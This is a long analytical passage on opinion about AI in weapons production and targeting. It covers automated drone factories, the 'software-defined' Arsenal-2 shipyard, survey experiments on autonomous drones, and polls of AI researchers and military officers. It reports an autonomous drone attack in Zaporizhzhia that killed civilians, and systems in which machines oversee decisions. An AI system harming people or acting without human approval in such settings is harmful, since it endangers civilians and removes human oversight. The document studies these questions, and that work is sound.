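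The design step was fairly conventional in a June 2026 demonstration by Machina, although it sounds more autonomous than the forming. Machina and nTop, an engineering software company, built an airframe about six feet long. Engineers entered the structural requirements and manufacturing limits into a model, and the software redrew the design whenever they changed a number. The two teams then compared 11 variants and ran 15 airflow simulations before they cut any metal, and on that account engineers chose the design.

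Inspection matters more for human control than the movement of the robot's arms. The robot can scan a finished part in three dimensions, but Aerospace & Defense Technology doesn't mention who accepts or scraps the part afterwards. If an engineer reads every scan, a person still checks each part before it reaches the armoury. If software passes parts by itself, nobody sees what it got wrong, which is a smaller version of the problem with image-analysis programs on the battlefield.

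Machina Labs' publicity suggests a much emptier factory than its staffing plans do. Its *Why Defense Manufacturing Needs Agile Factories Now* promises "increasingly lights-out production", meaning a plant that can run with nobody inside. Yet its planned large factory would have about 150 workers for 50 robotic cells, which Mehr says is close to the staffing of today's factories without robots. Axios' *Machina Labs plots huge robo-factory with $124 million raise* (2026) quotes him as expecting "a different blue collar", with workers using robots and tablets. The same number of workers could make many more parts, though, so labour per drone might fall even if nobody loses a job.

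Claims about speed also need discounting. Geekweek Interia reports that one cell takes two to five days to make an airframe. Running nonstop, a cell would make 73 to about 180 a year, and the first two planned sites, both in the continental United States, would make about 150 to 365 if each had one cell. Reaching 1,000 a year would take six to fourteen cells. The same article says the process cuts metal away, which conflicts with the account of bending sheets, so its technical details are not fully reliable.

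A factory in a shipping container does not necessarily use much AI. Ceder (2026) reports in *Firestorm Labs builds drones aboard USS Essex without shore resupply* that service members aboard the ship used a containerised "microfactory" to 3D-print 12 small drones. The appeal was making drones at sea without supplies from shore. Machina's cells, which might later be moved to somewhere like Kuwait, have the same appeal, and a commander who wants drones nearby may not care how much of the work a robot does.

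In the San Fernando Valley Business Journal's *Machina Expands Its Playbook* (2026), Mehr answered a question about the ethics of defence work by saying that Machina is part of the supply chain rather than a weapons manufacturer, and that "the morality of what's being built really lies with our customers". This view is familiar among suppliers, and it makes the factory's degree of automation morally irrelevant. AI developers that forbid customers to design weapons with their models take a different view of a supplier's responsibility. Mehr's argument is also weaker for LUCAS than for sheet metal in general, because the company knows that the airframe is for an attack drone.

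### What "software-defined" means at Arsenal-2

The second large project is a "software-defined" shipyard in Baltimore County, Maryland, which involves much less robotic decision-making than that label suggests. The White House and Anduril, an American company known for drones and military AI, announced it in October 2026. Harper (2026) reports in *White House, Anduril announce plans for new 'software-defined' shipyard* that the shipyard, Arsenal-2, will make components for Virginia-class attack submarines, and that two established shipbuilders will do the final assembly. The Navy's contract is worth up to $2.9 billion, and Anduril says it will add $3.7 billion of its own.

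Anduril's software for the yard, ArsenalOS, would link fabrication, the order of outfitting work, the movement of materials, inspection procedures and paperwork in one system. Workers and managers could see each job's progress. Digital instructions, sensors and automation would "support" welders, pipefitters, electricians, inspectors and other trades. As the company describes it, people would still do the welding and inspection with help from the software, which is far from AI running production with little human direction.

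Software can take decisions away from workers without replacing them. Anduril's president, Chris Brose, told reporters that the aim was to break complex tasks for very skilled workers into simpler ones so that more people could contribute. A welder in a yard organized this way might keep the job but lose most of the say over how to do it. A trade union could reasonably welcome the hiring but oppose the way the work is redesigned.

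None of this can be checked yet, because Anduril doesn't expect the yard to begin operating until 2030. The White House, a sponsor of the project, forecasts more than 13,000 jobs, but that figure includes indirect jobs outside the yard. Anduril is setting up a smaller facility in California to start work earlier on simpler parts such as torpedo tubes.

### Why governments are buying, and who might object

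Depleted stockpiles explain much of the demand for such projects. Long wars have used up large numbers of missiles and interceptors, and in July 2026 President Trump was expected to press defence executives to speed up production, as Renshaw (2026) reported in *Pressure mounts on US defense executives to boost weapons production*. Livingstone (2026) reported in *'Infrastructure is the weapon'* that the war with Iran also set start-ups racing to fit production lines for interceptor drones into containers.

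A government under that pressure may buy from a robotic factory because it needs drones, without having judged whether AI should run the factory. Its contracts are therefore stronger evidence of willingness to use robots than of considered acceptance. Legislators have asked for workers as well as machines. According to a Reagan Foundation panel summary (2026), Senator Jim Banks spoke of a "very real fear" of running out of munitions and said companies must maintain a workforce. Senator Ruben Gallego complained that the annual defence bill still gave industry too weak a signal to invest in equipment and trained staff.

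Most public information about the LUCAS cells and Arsenal-2 comes from executives and officials who want the projects to succeed. They would have little reason to publicise objections from a union, a safety inspector or neighbours, so their silence is not evidence of local consent. Arsenal-2 still needs permits and approvals before construction can start, and residents who object to the yard may get a hearing then. The public usually gets no such hearing before a military adopts targeting software.

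### A survey that would settle the question

A fairly simple experiment could replace most of this guesswork. Every respondent would first read about the same attack drone, made for their own country's army. Each would then see one of six descriptions, chosen at random:

| Stage | With human approval | Without human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Production | AI runs the factory that makes the drone. An engineer must approve each batch before it leaves. | AI runs the factory that makes the drone. Batches leave without anyone's approval. |
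| Target identification | AI finds possible targets for the drone. An analyst must approve each one before it goes on the target list. | AI finds possible targets for the drone. They go on the target list without anyone's approval. |
| Firing | AI selects a target for the drone to attack. An officer must approve each strike. | AI selects a target for the drone to attack. The drone strikes without anyone's approval. |

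The text would add that people do all the other work, so that respondents who read about the factory don't imagine a drone that also chooses its own targets. Respondents would say whether the use was acceptable, unacceptable or hard to judge. Because the descriptions would be assigned at random, any difference between groups larger than sampling error would come from the descriptions.

Suppose that 50% accept one version and the researchers want to be able to detect a fall to 40% in another. The usual formula for the number of people in each group is:

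n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the study 80% power, so it would detect a real fall of that size four times out of five. The middle bracket measures how much answers vary within the two groups, and the last is the squared difference. Six groups of 385 make 2,310 people, about as many as Morning Consult interviews for an ordinary national poll.

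Researchers would have to recruit more than 2,310 people if many couldn't answer and were left out. In the nine-country survey, 28.5% of the answers from France were "cannot assess". At that rate, researchers would need to recruit about 3,200 people to end up with 2,310.

A survey would need still more people to show whether removing human approval reduces support more at the firing stage than in the factory. This compares two differences, each with its own sampling error, which roughly doubles the number of people needed. Detecting a ten-point gap between the two drops in support would take about 785 people per group, or 4,700 in all.

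The larger study would be worth the money because it could separate two explanations that existing polls don't distinguish. If removing human approval barely reduces support for AI in the factory but greatly reduces support for AI in firing, people object to machines deciding whom to kill. If support falls by the same amount at every stage, they may want someone to check what AI does, as most Americans do with their medical scans. Low support for AI in the factory even with an engineer in charge would suggest another reason, perhaps worry about jobs or dislike of the arms trade, so the survey should also ask people for their reasons.

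## Why is the decision to fire judged differently, and what changes people's minds?

There is far more evidence on the decision to fire than on weapons production. Philosophers, lawyers and campaigners have argued for years that this decision deserves special treatment, and since 2013 political scientists have tested some of their arguments on the public.

Four arguments could justify judging the decision to fire differently. If a machine makes that decision, nobody may be answerable for a wrongful killing, the killing may violate human dignity, and the machine may make more mistakes than a person would. When AI helps build a weapon, someone usually still has a choice to make before anyone is killed. A sound argument may have little to do with why people object, so its logic and its influence on opinion need separate tests.

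These arguments apply to a Russian drone attack on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026. According to Moffett's *Faster, not wiser* (2026), the drones were beyond their operators' control and relied on software trained to attack fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its path and exploded near three people running for shelter, killing Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. Moffett calls this the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, although the civilians weren't the target.

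### Who answers for a wrongful killing?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create what is now usually called a responsibility gap. Sparrow starts from the premise that it is wrong to fight a war in which nobody can answer for the deaths, and then considers who might answer for an autonomous weapon's mistake:

- The programmers may have warned that the system would sometimes attack the wrong thing, and they can't control what it does after they finish their work.
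- The commander sent the weapon out but didn't pick the target. The more the weapon really chooses for itself, the less fair it is to blame the commander for its choice.
- The machine picked the target, but it can't suffer, so punishing it would be meaningless.

If it would be unfair to blame any of them, Sparrow concludes, armies shouldn't use the weapon.

The best objection is that armies already divide responsibility for acts that no single person controls. Marcus Schulzke, cited in *Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 2023), points out that military and civilian leaders constrain what soldiers do and share responsibility for it. On this view, programmers and commanders are responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon to the extent that they failed to do what was needed to prevent it.

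That would cover much of what happened in Zaporizhzhia. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets is probably a war crime, and people made that choice before the drones took off. It is harder to blame anyone for the navigation error, but the same is true when a shell's fuse fails. The gap in responsibility is therefore widest when everyone took proper care and the weapon still did something nobody could have foreseen. Even then, some scholars doubt that a just war requires someone to blame.

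The responsibility gap in Sparrow's argument is a reason to worry about unsupervised machines wherever their mistakes can kill, not only when they fire weapons. If software runs a munitions plant and passes a batch of faulty fuses that no one checked, it may be just as hard to find a person who deserves the blame.

### Is it worse to be killed by a machine?

The dignity argument is about how a person dies, regardless of how many die. Rosendorf and colleagues quote the political scientist Frank Sauer, who says a machine taking a life "has no conception of what its action means". A soldier can hesitate, recognise someone as a person and hold fire, but a program that matches sensor readings to a profile can't, and the victim has nobody to appeal to. In 2024 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots warned of weapons that reduce their targets "to data points" (Lushenko, 2025, *Dehumanization and Public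 Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*).

Better technology wouldn't answer this objection, because even a perfectly accurate machine wouldn't understand what it was doing. This objection is therefore the clearest case of principled opposition, which doesn't depend on results.

Critics reply that the argument compares machines with an idealised soldier. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges objections that rest on machines not being human, including the claim that a combatant who decides to kill must suffer psychologically and risk sacrifice. An artillery crew that fires at map coordinates may never learn who was there, and the people under the shells can't appeal to the crew's compassion. It may also make no difference to the victims whether a person or a program chose them.

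A defender of the dignity argument could answer that somebody at least judged that particular place worth shelling. The objection would then apply to weapons that search for people but not to those that shoot down missiles. Even so, the dignity argument gives a better reason to distinguish firing from production than the responsibility gap does, since a robot that welds a casing isn't treating anyone as a target. It gives a weaker reason to distinguish firing from target identification, because software that adds a man to a list of suspected fighters has already treated him as a data point, even if an officer later approves the strike.

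### What if the machine makes fewer mistakes?

The worry that a machine will kill the wrong people doesn't depend on a theory of dignity. Rosendorf and colleagues list the usual reasons for it: algorithms can miss context that a person would notice, and may keep repeating an error because they don't detect it. The highly automated Patriot air-defence system has mistaken friendly aircraft for enemy missiles.

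Opposition to autonomous weapons based only on the errors of today's machines is conditional, meaning that it depends on expected results. A future weapon might identify targets better than a soldier because it has more sensors, feels no anger and needn't shoot first to protect itself. Someone who opposes autonomous weapons only because of errors should then change their mind.

Misidentifying a target is only one kind of error. By Moffett's account, the drone in Zaporizhzhia failed at navigation. People may also hold machines to a higher standard. Psychologists have found that people forgive human errors more readily than machine errors, and that they often prefer a human expert even when an algorithm does better, a pattern known as algorithm aversion. A weapon might therefore need to be clearly better than a soldier before people treat it as equally good.

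### How much does a later human choice excuse the factory?

A shell in a warehouse hasn't killed anyone, and everyone who handles it later could still refuse to pass it on or fire it, but nobody can correct a mistake once it has been fired. Many legal systems also give weight to later choices, treating a person's free and deliberate act as breaking the causal link between an earlier act and the harm. This would explain why people might accept a robot that makes shells but object to one that fires them.

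But production determines how much force a commander has available. Suppose an army carries out 100 drone attacks a month, and four of them kill a civilian by mistake. Better software then halves the error rate to 2%, while an automated factory makes drones so cheap that the army can afford 500 attacks a month. Ten attacks a month now kill a civilian, even if an officer carefully approves every one. These figures are invented, but they show how a factory can affect the number of deaths more than an improvement in targeting does.

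The argument also assumes that the person who later decides to fire has real control over what the weapon does. An operator who launches a drone that searches for targets by itself can't correct a flaw in its recognition software, and every copy has the same flaw. The decision to fire therefore excuses the maker of such a drone less than the maker of an ordinary shell, whether people or robots assemble the drone.

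Researchers have tested the other three arguments on the public, though only for firing.

### An experiment on error, responsibility and dignity

In June 2022 Rosendorf and colleagues surveyed 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Participants read about a UN-mandated force fighting Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander could send either a remote-controlled drone, with a human pilot choosing what to hit, or an autonomous drone, with a computer program choosing. Both would keep the force's troops out of danger, but either might mistake civilians for insurgents. Participants then said which drone they wanted the commander to use.

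The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the story. One gave no information about the risk of misidentifying civilians. In three others, data from past operations showed that the risk was equal, modestly higher with the human pilot, or much higher with the human pilot. The fifth version combined equal risk with a statement that officers would be held accountable for unlawful killings.

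With no information about risk, only 7% chose the autonomous drone. Rosendorf and colleagues report the other results as odds ratios. The odds are the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who didn't, so 7% gives 0.07 ÷ 0.93, or about 0.075. Equal risk multiplied the odds by 2.011, to about 0.151, which converts back to a share of 0.151 ÷ 1.151, or 13%. The same calculation gives approximate shares for the other versions:

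| What participants read about the risk | Odds ratio against the row above | Share choosing the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 | about 13% |
| Modestly higher with the human pilot | 10.2 | about 61% |
| Much higher with the human pilot | 1.2 (not statistically significant) | about 66% |

A modest advantage in accuracy turned a small minority into a majority. Part of the initial resistance came from the assumption that the autonomous drone would make more errors. In a separate survey, 300 Americans who read the version without risk information put the chance of misidentification at around 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one.

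Concern about error can't fully explain the preference for human pilots, because about 87% of participants still wanted one when the risks were equal. But participants had to pick one drone, so even a faint preference for a person would have been enough to determine their choice. Most of these people seem to have had a real preference, which they abandoned when it would have meant more civilian deaths.

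About a third of respondents chose the human pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians. They are the respondents most likely to oppose autonomous weapons on principle, but some may not have believed the figures. A real defence ministry would face much more disbelief, since it would be vouching for its own weapon and its critics would dispute the data. The experiment supports the conclusion that many Americans would back autonomous weapons if they accepted proof that the weapons were more reliable than human-operated ones. Rosendorf and colleagues make the broader claim that the public will support the weapons if they prove more reliable.

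The promise of accountability made no significant difference. In a separate survey of 1,037 people, 57% thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for civilian deaths caused by the autonomous drone, and 55% said the same of moral responsibility. But these beliefs didn't predict which drone people chose.

This is weak evidence against Sparrow. He thinks it would be unfair to punish an officer for a machine's choice, so a promise to punish officers doesn't address his point. The comparison was also fairly small, with 391 people in two groups, so it had a good chance of detecting a rise from about 13% only if the rise was roughly 11 percentage points or more.

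To measure concern for dignity, the researchers surveyed the same participants again a month later, and 836 responded. Participants rated how far they agreed that "even terrorists should be treated with dignity" and that only humans should be allowed to kill humans. They also judged whether an imaginary autonomous execution machine would be a worse violation of prisoners' dignity. People who scored higher on these questions were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone. This link weakened when the human pilot was even modestly more likely to hit civilians.

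The researchers didn't vary dignity at random, so this result is only a correlation. One of the three questions also nearly repeats the question about which drone to choose, which would produce a correlation by itself. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71% saw no difference in dignity between the two deaths, but 41% thought being killed by the program was less ethical. Many people apparently feel that something is wrong with being killed by a program without thinking of dignity. "Humans have compassion, computers don't," one participant wrote.

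People's stated reasons suggest a different order of importance from the experiment, in which error mattered most. In a 2020 Ipsos poll that Rosendorf and colleagues cite, opponents mentioned a moral line (about 66%) more often than a lack of accountability (about 53%), much as they had in 2018. Both findings can be true, because a moral line may be the first thing that comes to mind when a pollster asks about killer robots in general, while a choice between two drones makes people weigh that line against lives.

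### Can people with moral convictions change their minds?

It would be easy to conclude that moral objections are firm and practical ones are flexible. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, argue that this runs together two separate matters: whether people hold their view as a moral conviction, and whether they are concerned about the weapon itself or its results. Combining the two gives four kinds of reasoning. Horowitz and Maxey (2020), in *Morally Opposed?*, an earlier draft, gave them names, which seem to fit the two dimensions like this:

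| | Concerned about results | Concerned about the weapon itself |
|---|---|---|
| Moral conviction | Moral outcome: "It's wrong if it kills more civilians." | Moral instinct: "A machine should never kill a person." |
| No moral conviction | Operational outcome: "It has to work better than what we have." | Technology sceptic: "I don't trust machines like that." |

The quotations are invented examples. People in the "moral outcome" box may feel as strongly as those who think machines should never kill, but good evidence that a weapon spares civilians should change their minds. A poll that finds widespread moral concern therefore can't show how many opponents would stay opposed given such evidence.

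Horowitz and Maxey tested the scheme in two rounds of the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a large American survey. They found that moral conviction was widespread, that people opposed the weapons for different reasons, and that some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. That fits the drone experiment, in which information about civilians changed people's views. It may also help explain why principled opposition was so weakly related to ratings of autonomous defence in the nine-country survey.

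Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered an experiment in May 2026 that could more directly count the opponents who won't change their minds. They planned to recruit about 1,500 Americans and ask half about autonomous weapons and half about AI judges. Within each half, some would read about a system with human oversight and some about one without. The researchers would then ask participants whether they would accept the AI if it did 1% better than people, then 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. They would ask anyone still refusing about improvements of up to 100%. Those who refused every improvement would count as "never-switchers".

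The study also tests whether participants will give up money to act on their views. The researchers set aside $100 for an organisation that campaigns against such AI. For the weapons group, this is Stop Killer Robots. Participants can cancel, cut, raise or double the donation, but they lose part or all of a small bonus if they change it. The results should help distinguish people who would accept a weapon only if it were much better from those who would not accept it however much it improved.

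### Does the effect hold in other countries?

Most of these experiments used American participants, and many of their scenarios involved terrorists, whom people may be more willing to let a machine kill. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana, Vranka and Anja Dahlmann (*International Studies Quarterly*, February 2026), addressed both problems with an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. The experiment varied the risk of misidentifying targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

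People in all four countries responded similarly to the risk information, according to *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a summary from the team's institute, Peace Research Center Prague. The type of enemy had no significant effect. Chinese respondents were more supportive overall than the others, as they tended to be in the nine-country survey.

The result for the type of enemy makes the 2022 experiment more convincing, because its scenario involved Boko Haram and might otherwise have exaggerated support. The enemy could still matter in some cases. People whose country is being invaded might judge differently from people reading about an imaginary aggressor, and none of the four countries was being invaded.

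### Do soldiers' lives and foreign rivals make a difference?

The political scientist Michael Horowitz found in a 2016 experiment that Americans supported autonomous weapons more when they read that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. Among people who read neither claim, 38% supported the weapons, 48% opposed them and 15% were unsure. These figures come from *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), a critical post by the political scientist Charli Carpenter on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

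Carpenter also writes that 50% remained strongly opposed after reading the favourable information. That is higher than the 48% who opposed the weapons without reading it, so the two figures probably come from different questions. The experiment is better evidence that context affects people's views than of how many people change their minds.

Foreign competition has a similar effect on support for developing the weapons. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that support in Gallup's 2025 survey rose from 39% to 53%, and opposition fell from 48% to 32%, when Americans were asked to imagine that other countries developed such weapons first.

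Unlike the drone experiment, this comparison wasn't randomised. The same people heard both questions, and they may have thought the one detail that differed was supposed to change their answer. Most found that detail plausible, as 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that a foreign government would attack the United States with AI within 20 years.

An experiment in *AI on the Battlefield?* supports the finding. Among 2,500 Americans surveyed, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. Fear of an attack can't easily explain the effect of allies. Some people may take an ally's decision as a sign that the weapons are respectable, or may not want their country to fall behind anyone.

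Competition didn't change support for international cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their country to keep up and still want every country to stop, so a government can't treat support for an arms programme as opposition to a treaty.

Gallup asked about developing weapons, which happens well before anyone fires them. Fear of falling behind is at least as much a reason to build a stockpile as to let weapons choose their own targets, so it might also increase support for AI-run factories, though nobody has tested this.

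None of this evidence shows whether support falls when autonomous weapons perform worse. Horowitz compared weapons that worked better with weapons that didn't, but never described them as definitely worse. Rosendorf and colleagues likewise never told people in the 2022 experiment that the autonomous drone was more likely to hit civilians. Only 7% chose that drone to begin with, so support couldn't have fallen much. Gallup's 39% could fall much further, and a question that mentioned the deaths in Zaporizhzhia might lower it.

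### Can a poll measure the public conscience?

Whether public opinion is firm or flexible could matter in law because of the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899. Where no treaty covers a weapon, the clause refers states to the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". Human Rights Watch invoked it in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Campaigners argue that if most people find these weapons abhorrent, that is a legal reason against them. Opponents of a ban reply that public opinion is too fickle and easily manipulated to serve as a legal standard.

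In 2013 Carpenter surveyed 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons through YouGov, and about 55% were opposed. She also asked people to explain their answers in their own words. In Good Authority, a political science site, she reports that three of the four most common themes among opponents were humanity, moral conscience and civilians. "Killing should be subject to conscience which is an attribute machines lack," one person wrote. Supporters mostly wanted to protect American troops, and hardly anyone suggested that the weapons might commit fewer war crimes.

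Horowitz concluded from his experiment that it was "too early" to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the clause. Carpenter made three objections:

- His questions led people towards an answer. To learn what people think, a researcher should ask neutrally and let them explain.
- He offered only favourable scenarios and none in which the weapons went wrong or killed civilians.
- He measured when people will set their morals aside for practical reasons. Some people will accept torture if a pollster assures them that it works, but that doesn't make torture compatible with the public conscience.

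Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (2016) that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience, only to show that opinion depends on context. Most people know little about autonomous weapons, so a neutral question may record a passing reaction that the first serious political debate would change. He also argued that no question is entirely neutral. Someone who dislikes all weapons will say no to autonomous ones, and a poll will count that as an objection to autonomy.

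He explained that he had left out unfavourable scenarios because Carpenter had already shown that people started out opposed. He wanted to see whether they would stay opposed after hearing good news about the weapons. He agreed that future researchers should test bad news as well.

Carpenter and Horowitz disagree mainly about what counts as conscience. In a comment under Horowitz's post, Carpenter wrote that the word refers to what people think is moral, as opposed to expedient, and that Horowitz, in his questions, had asked people to switch their consciences off. Horowitz doubts that morality and expediency can be separated so neatly. He argues that the clause doesn't limit conscience to moral beliefs, and that a moral judgement can take consequences into account. People might want to protect civilians because it is right or because it makes a war look legitimate.

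Carpenter is right about the 2016 experiment. Learning that a weapon protects their own side's soldiers gives people a reason to want it, but it doesn't address the worry that the weapon will kill somebody else's civilians. A person could support the weapon for that reason and still feel it is wrong.

The later drone experiment is harder for Carpenter to dismiss because it gave people a humanitarian reason to choose the autonomous drone. Most participants chose it after learning that it was less likely to kill civilians, and they may have been following their consciences. Carpenter herself calls the belief that such weapons would protect civilians better a moral argument. Few of her respondents thought of it unprompted, but they might still accept it if it turned out to be true.

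A study of nuclear weapons by Press, Sagan and Valentino shows why the choice between the two views matters. In one of the study's scenarios, as described by a reader of Carpenter's post, a nuclear strike was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy a laboratory but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100. Even so, 39% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike and 52% were willing to approve it. The public conscience therefore barely restrains even the use of nuclear weapons if it is whatever people say under pressure. It forbids much more if it is what people say when nobody has given them a reason to make an exception, but that restraint may not hold when a government most wants to use the weapon.

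Lawyers disagree about what the clause means, and no poll can settle that. Polls can still count against a claim that all of humanity agrees. Carpenter accepted that American data weren't enough and called for global surveys. Ipsos' own summary of the 2018 poll, *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose…*, shows that most people were opposed, but half of Indians were in favour and Israelis were evenly split.

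## Do soldiers and AI researchers draw the same line?

AI researchers and soldiers, like the public, object most to machines that use force without a person in charge, but they differ in how far the objection goes. Most AI researchers in the main survey of their views opposed anyone in their country working on autonomous weapons. Officers' and cadets' answers depended much more on what a system could do and whom it might kill. No known survey of either group covers AI running a weapons factory.

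### What AI researchers said in 2019

The broadest survey of AI researchers on military work dates from September and October 2019. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

The researchers said whether they supported or opposed others in their country working on military and intelligence projects. Each of them saw two of these three, chosen at random, so at most about 350 people judged each project:

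- Logistics algorithms would help the military with the "storage, purchasing and transportation of weapons and food".
- Surveillance tools would help intelligence agencies analyse images, video, sound and text.
- Lethal autonomous weapons could target and fire on their own once a person had activated them.

| Project | Average rating, from −2 (strongly oppose) to +2 (strongly support) | Strongly opposed |
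|---|---|---|
| Logistics algorithms | +0.5 | 6% |
| Surveillance tools | −0.3 | 20% |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | −1.3 | 58% |

AI researchers rank military uses of AI in much the same order as the public, but their ratings drop far more steeply. The researchers' average rating fell by 45% of the scale from logistics to weapons. In the nine-country survey, the American average fell by 15% of the scale from satellite images to autonomous defence. Some of that difference must come from the questions, since the public rated the use of a defensive system and the researchers rated work on weapons in general.

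No survey of AI researchers has covered weapons production. The closest item was about a logistics project that included moving food as well as weapons, and few people would refuse to deliver food to soldiers. Still, only 6% strongly opposed the project, so few of these researchers seem to have rejected everything that helps an army fight.

Zhang and colleagues asked opponents of each project what they would do if their own organisation took it on. For autonomous weapons, 75% of opponents said they would avoid working on the project, 42% said they would resign or threaten to, and fewer than 1% said they would do nothing. Those who would resign or threaten to made up 31% of everyone asked about the weapons, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the researchers opposed them.

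People risk nothing by threatening to resign in a survey, and many of these respondents were unlikely ever to face the choice. About 80% worked in academia and a third were still doctoral students, both higher shares than among the researchers who didn't reply. The survey also combined resigning and threatening to resign into one answer, though threatening is a much smaller sacrifice.

The researchers may also have objected to the use of AI in earlier stages of an attack. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon project whose software analysed images but didn't fire weapons, after about 3,000 employees signed a petition against it. In the survey, 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. However, the question mentioned the employees' ethical concerns, and some respondents may have approved of a company listening to its staff without objecting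 to the software.

Distrust of the armed forces could explain part of the researchers' opposition. On a scale from 0 to 3, those working in the United States rated their trust in the US military to shape AI in the public interest at an average of 0.73, compared with 1.56 among the American public in 2018. Someone with so little trust in the military might also object to a new missile aimed by a person, but the survey didn't include such a weapon for comparison.

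The results are now mainly of historical interest because the survey took place before ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, either of which could have changed researchers' minds. A survey of American AI professionals by Aiken, Kagan and Page, published in 2020, also found more opposition to battlefield uses than to other military work. Its title contrasts "cool projects" with "expanding the efficiency of the murderous American war machine". No comparable survey of AI workers appears to have followed the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, so nobody can say what share of today's workforce would refuse.

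### Officers can support a system they don't trust

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, ran two experiments in October 2023 with officers there and at the Naval War College. Many of these officers have served in combat, and the armed forces will choose future generals and admirals from among them, but they aren't a representative sample of the military.

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes the first experiment. Four groups of officers read about a military technology that used AI for either battlefield decisions or strategy, overseen by either people or machines. A fifth group read a version without these details. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and support for it from 1 to 5.

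When machines oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 18.8% lower than in the fifth group and support was 18.3% lower. When people oversaw them, trust was 10.5% lower than in the fifth group.

Officers supported battlefield decisions under machine oversight more than any other use, about 6.5% above the fifth group, and their support was significantly higher than their trust. Lushenko suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept a kind of warfare they don't really favour, because their commanders believe faster attacks will win future wars. The officers may also have thought that an unreliable system was better than none against an enemy that had one.

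This result doesn't show that officers favour autonomous weapons. Lushenko calls the battlefield use "minotaur warfare", in which machines control people in combat, for example by directing patrols or warships. An officer could support software that directs a patrol's movements and still want the patrol to decide whether to shoot.

### Civilian deaths mattered more than autonomy

The second experiment tested which features of a system affect officers' trust. Nearly 100 officers each read nine descriptions of a new technology that the US Army was using in a large war. The descriptions randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose and precision, how much it did by itself and how many civilians died. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports the officers' trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

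Officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for those that shared control with a person. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision." But more human control didn't always mean more trust, because officers also trusted fully manual systems less than those with shared control. Purpose made a smaller difference. Trust was 0.07 higher when the system collected intelligence than when it carried out strikes, although full autonomy reduced trust more when the purpose was strikes.

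Civilian deaths had by far the largest effect. The highest death toll lowered trust by 0.31 compared with a toll of 0 to 2, while full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. The size of each effect depends on how far apart the researcher sets the options, so these figures don't prove that officers care three times as much about civilians as about human control. One officer mentioned systems that could kill 1,000 to 2,000 civilians, which almost anyone would distrust.

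These officers trusted fully autonomous systems less, but their average of 0.59 was above the middle of the scale, so on average they didn't distrust them. That fits conditional opposition better than principled opposition. So does one officer's demand for "precision above 95 percent accuracy" from strike systems with no human to hold accountable.

The 2026 article presents the experiment as evidence about strategic decisions, such as those leaders make in a crisis. *Trust but Verify*, Lushenko's earlier account of the same experiment for the Modern War Institute, presents it as evidence about the battlefield. The earlier reading is closer to what the officers judged, because they read about a new technology used by army forces.

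In November 2023 Lushenko gave the survey to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares American university students to become officers. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They also tolerated more mistakes in identifying targets, particularly when a system contributed most to the mission. They may have grown up more comfortable with software, but they hadn't yet been held responsible for a strike that hit the wrong people.

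### Would Australian cadets serve beside armed robots?

Surveys outside the United States asked different questions, so their percentages don't measure national differences. They do help to show where soldiers become reluctant.

Galliott and Wyatt's *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems* reports a 2019 survey of more than 800 trainees at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The survey asked whether they would deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots, so it measured willingness rather than acceptance.

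About 94% would deploy with a robot if an operator had to control its every function, and around 87% would if it also performed some preprogrammed functions by itself. The share fell to 52% for a robot that could decide how to use force in predefined areas without direct human oversight. The last robot in the survey could set and complete its own tasks anywhere without human input, and learn from its mistakes.

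In Galliott and Wyatt's figures for the last robot, 42% of trainees in the navy, 48% in the army and 50% in the air force were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it, which works out at about 47% overall. That becomes a majority only if trainees who were unsure are included, so the figures don't support the paper's conclusion that a "significant majority" would be unwilling to deploy with fully autonomous weapons.

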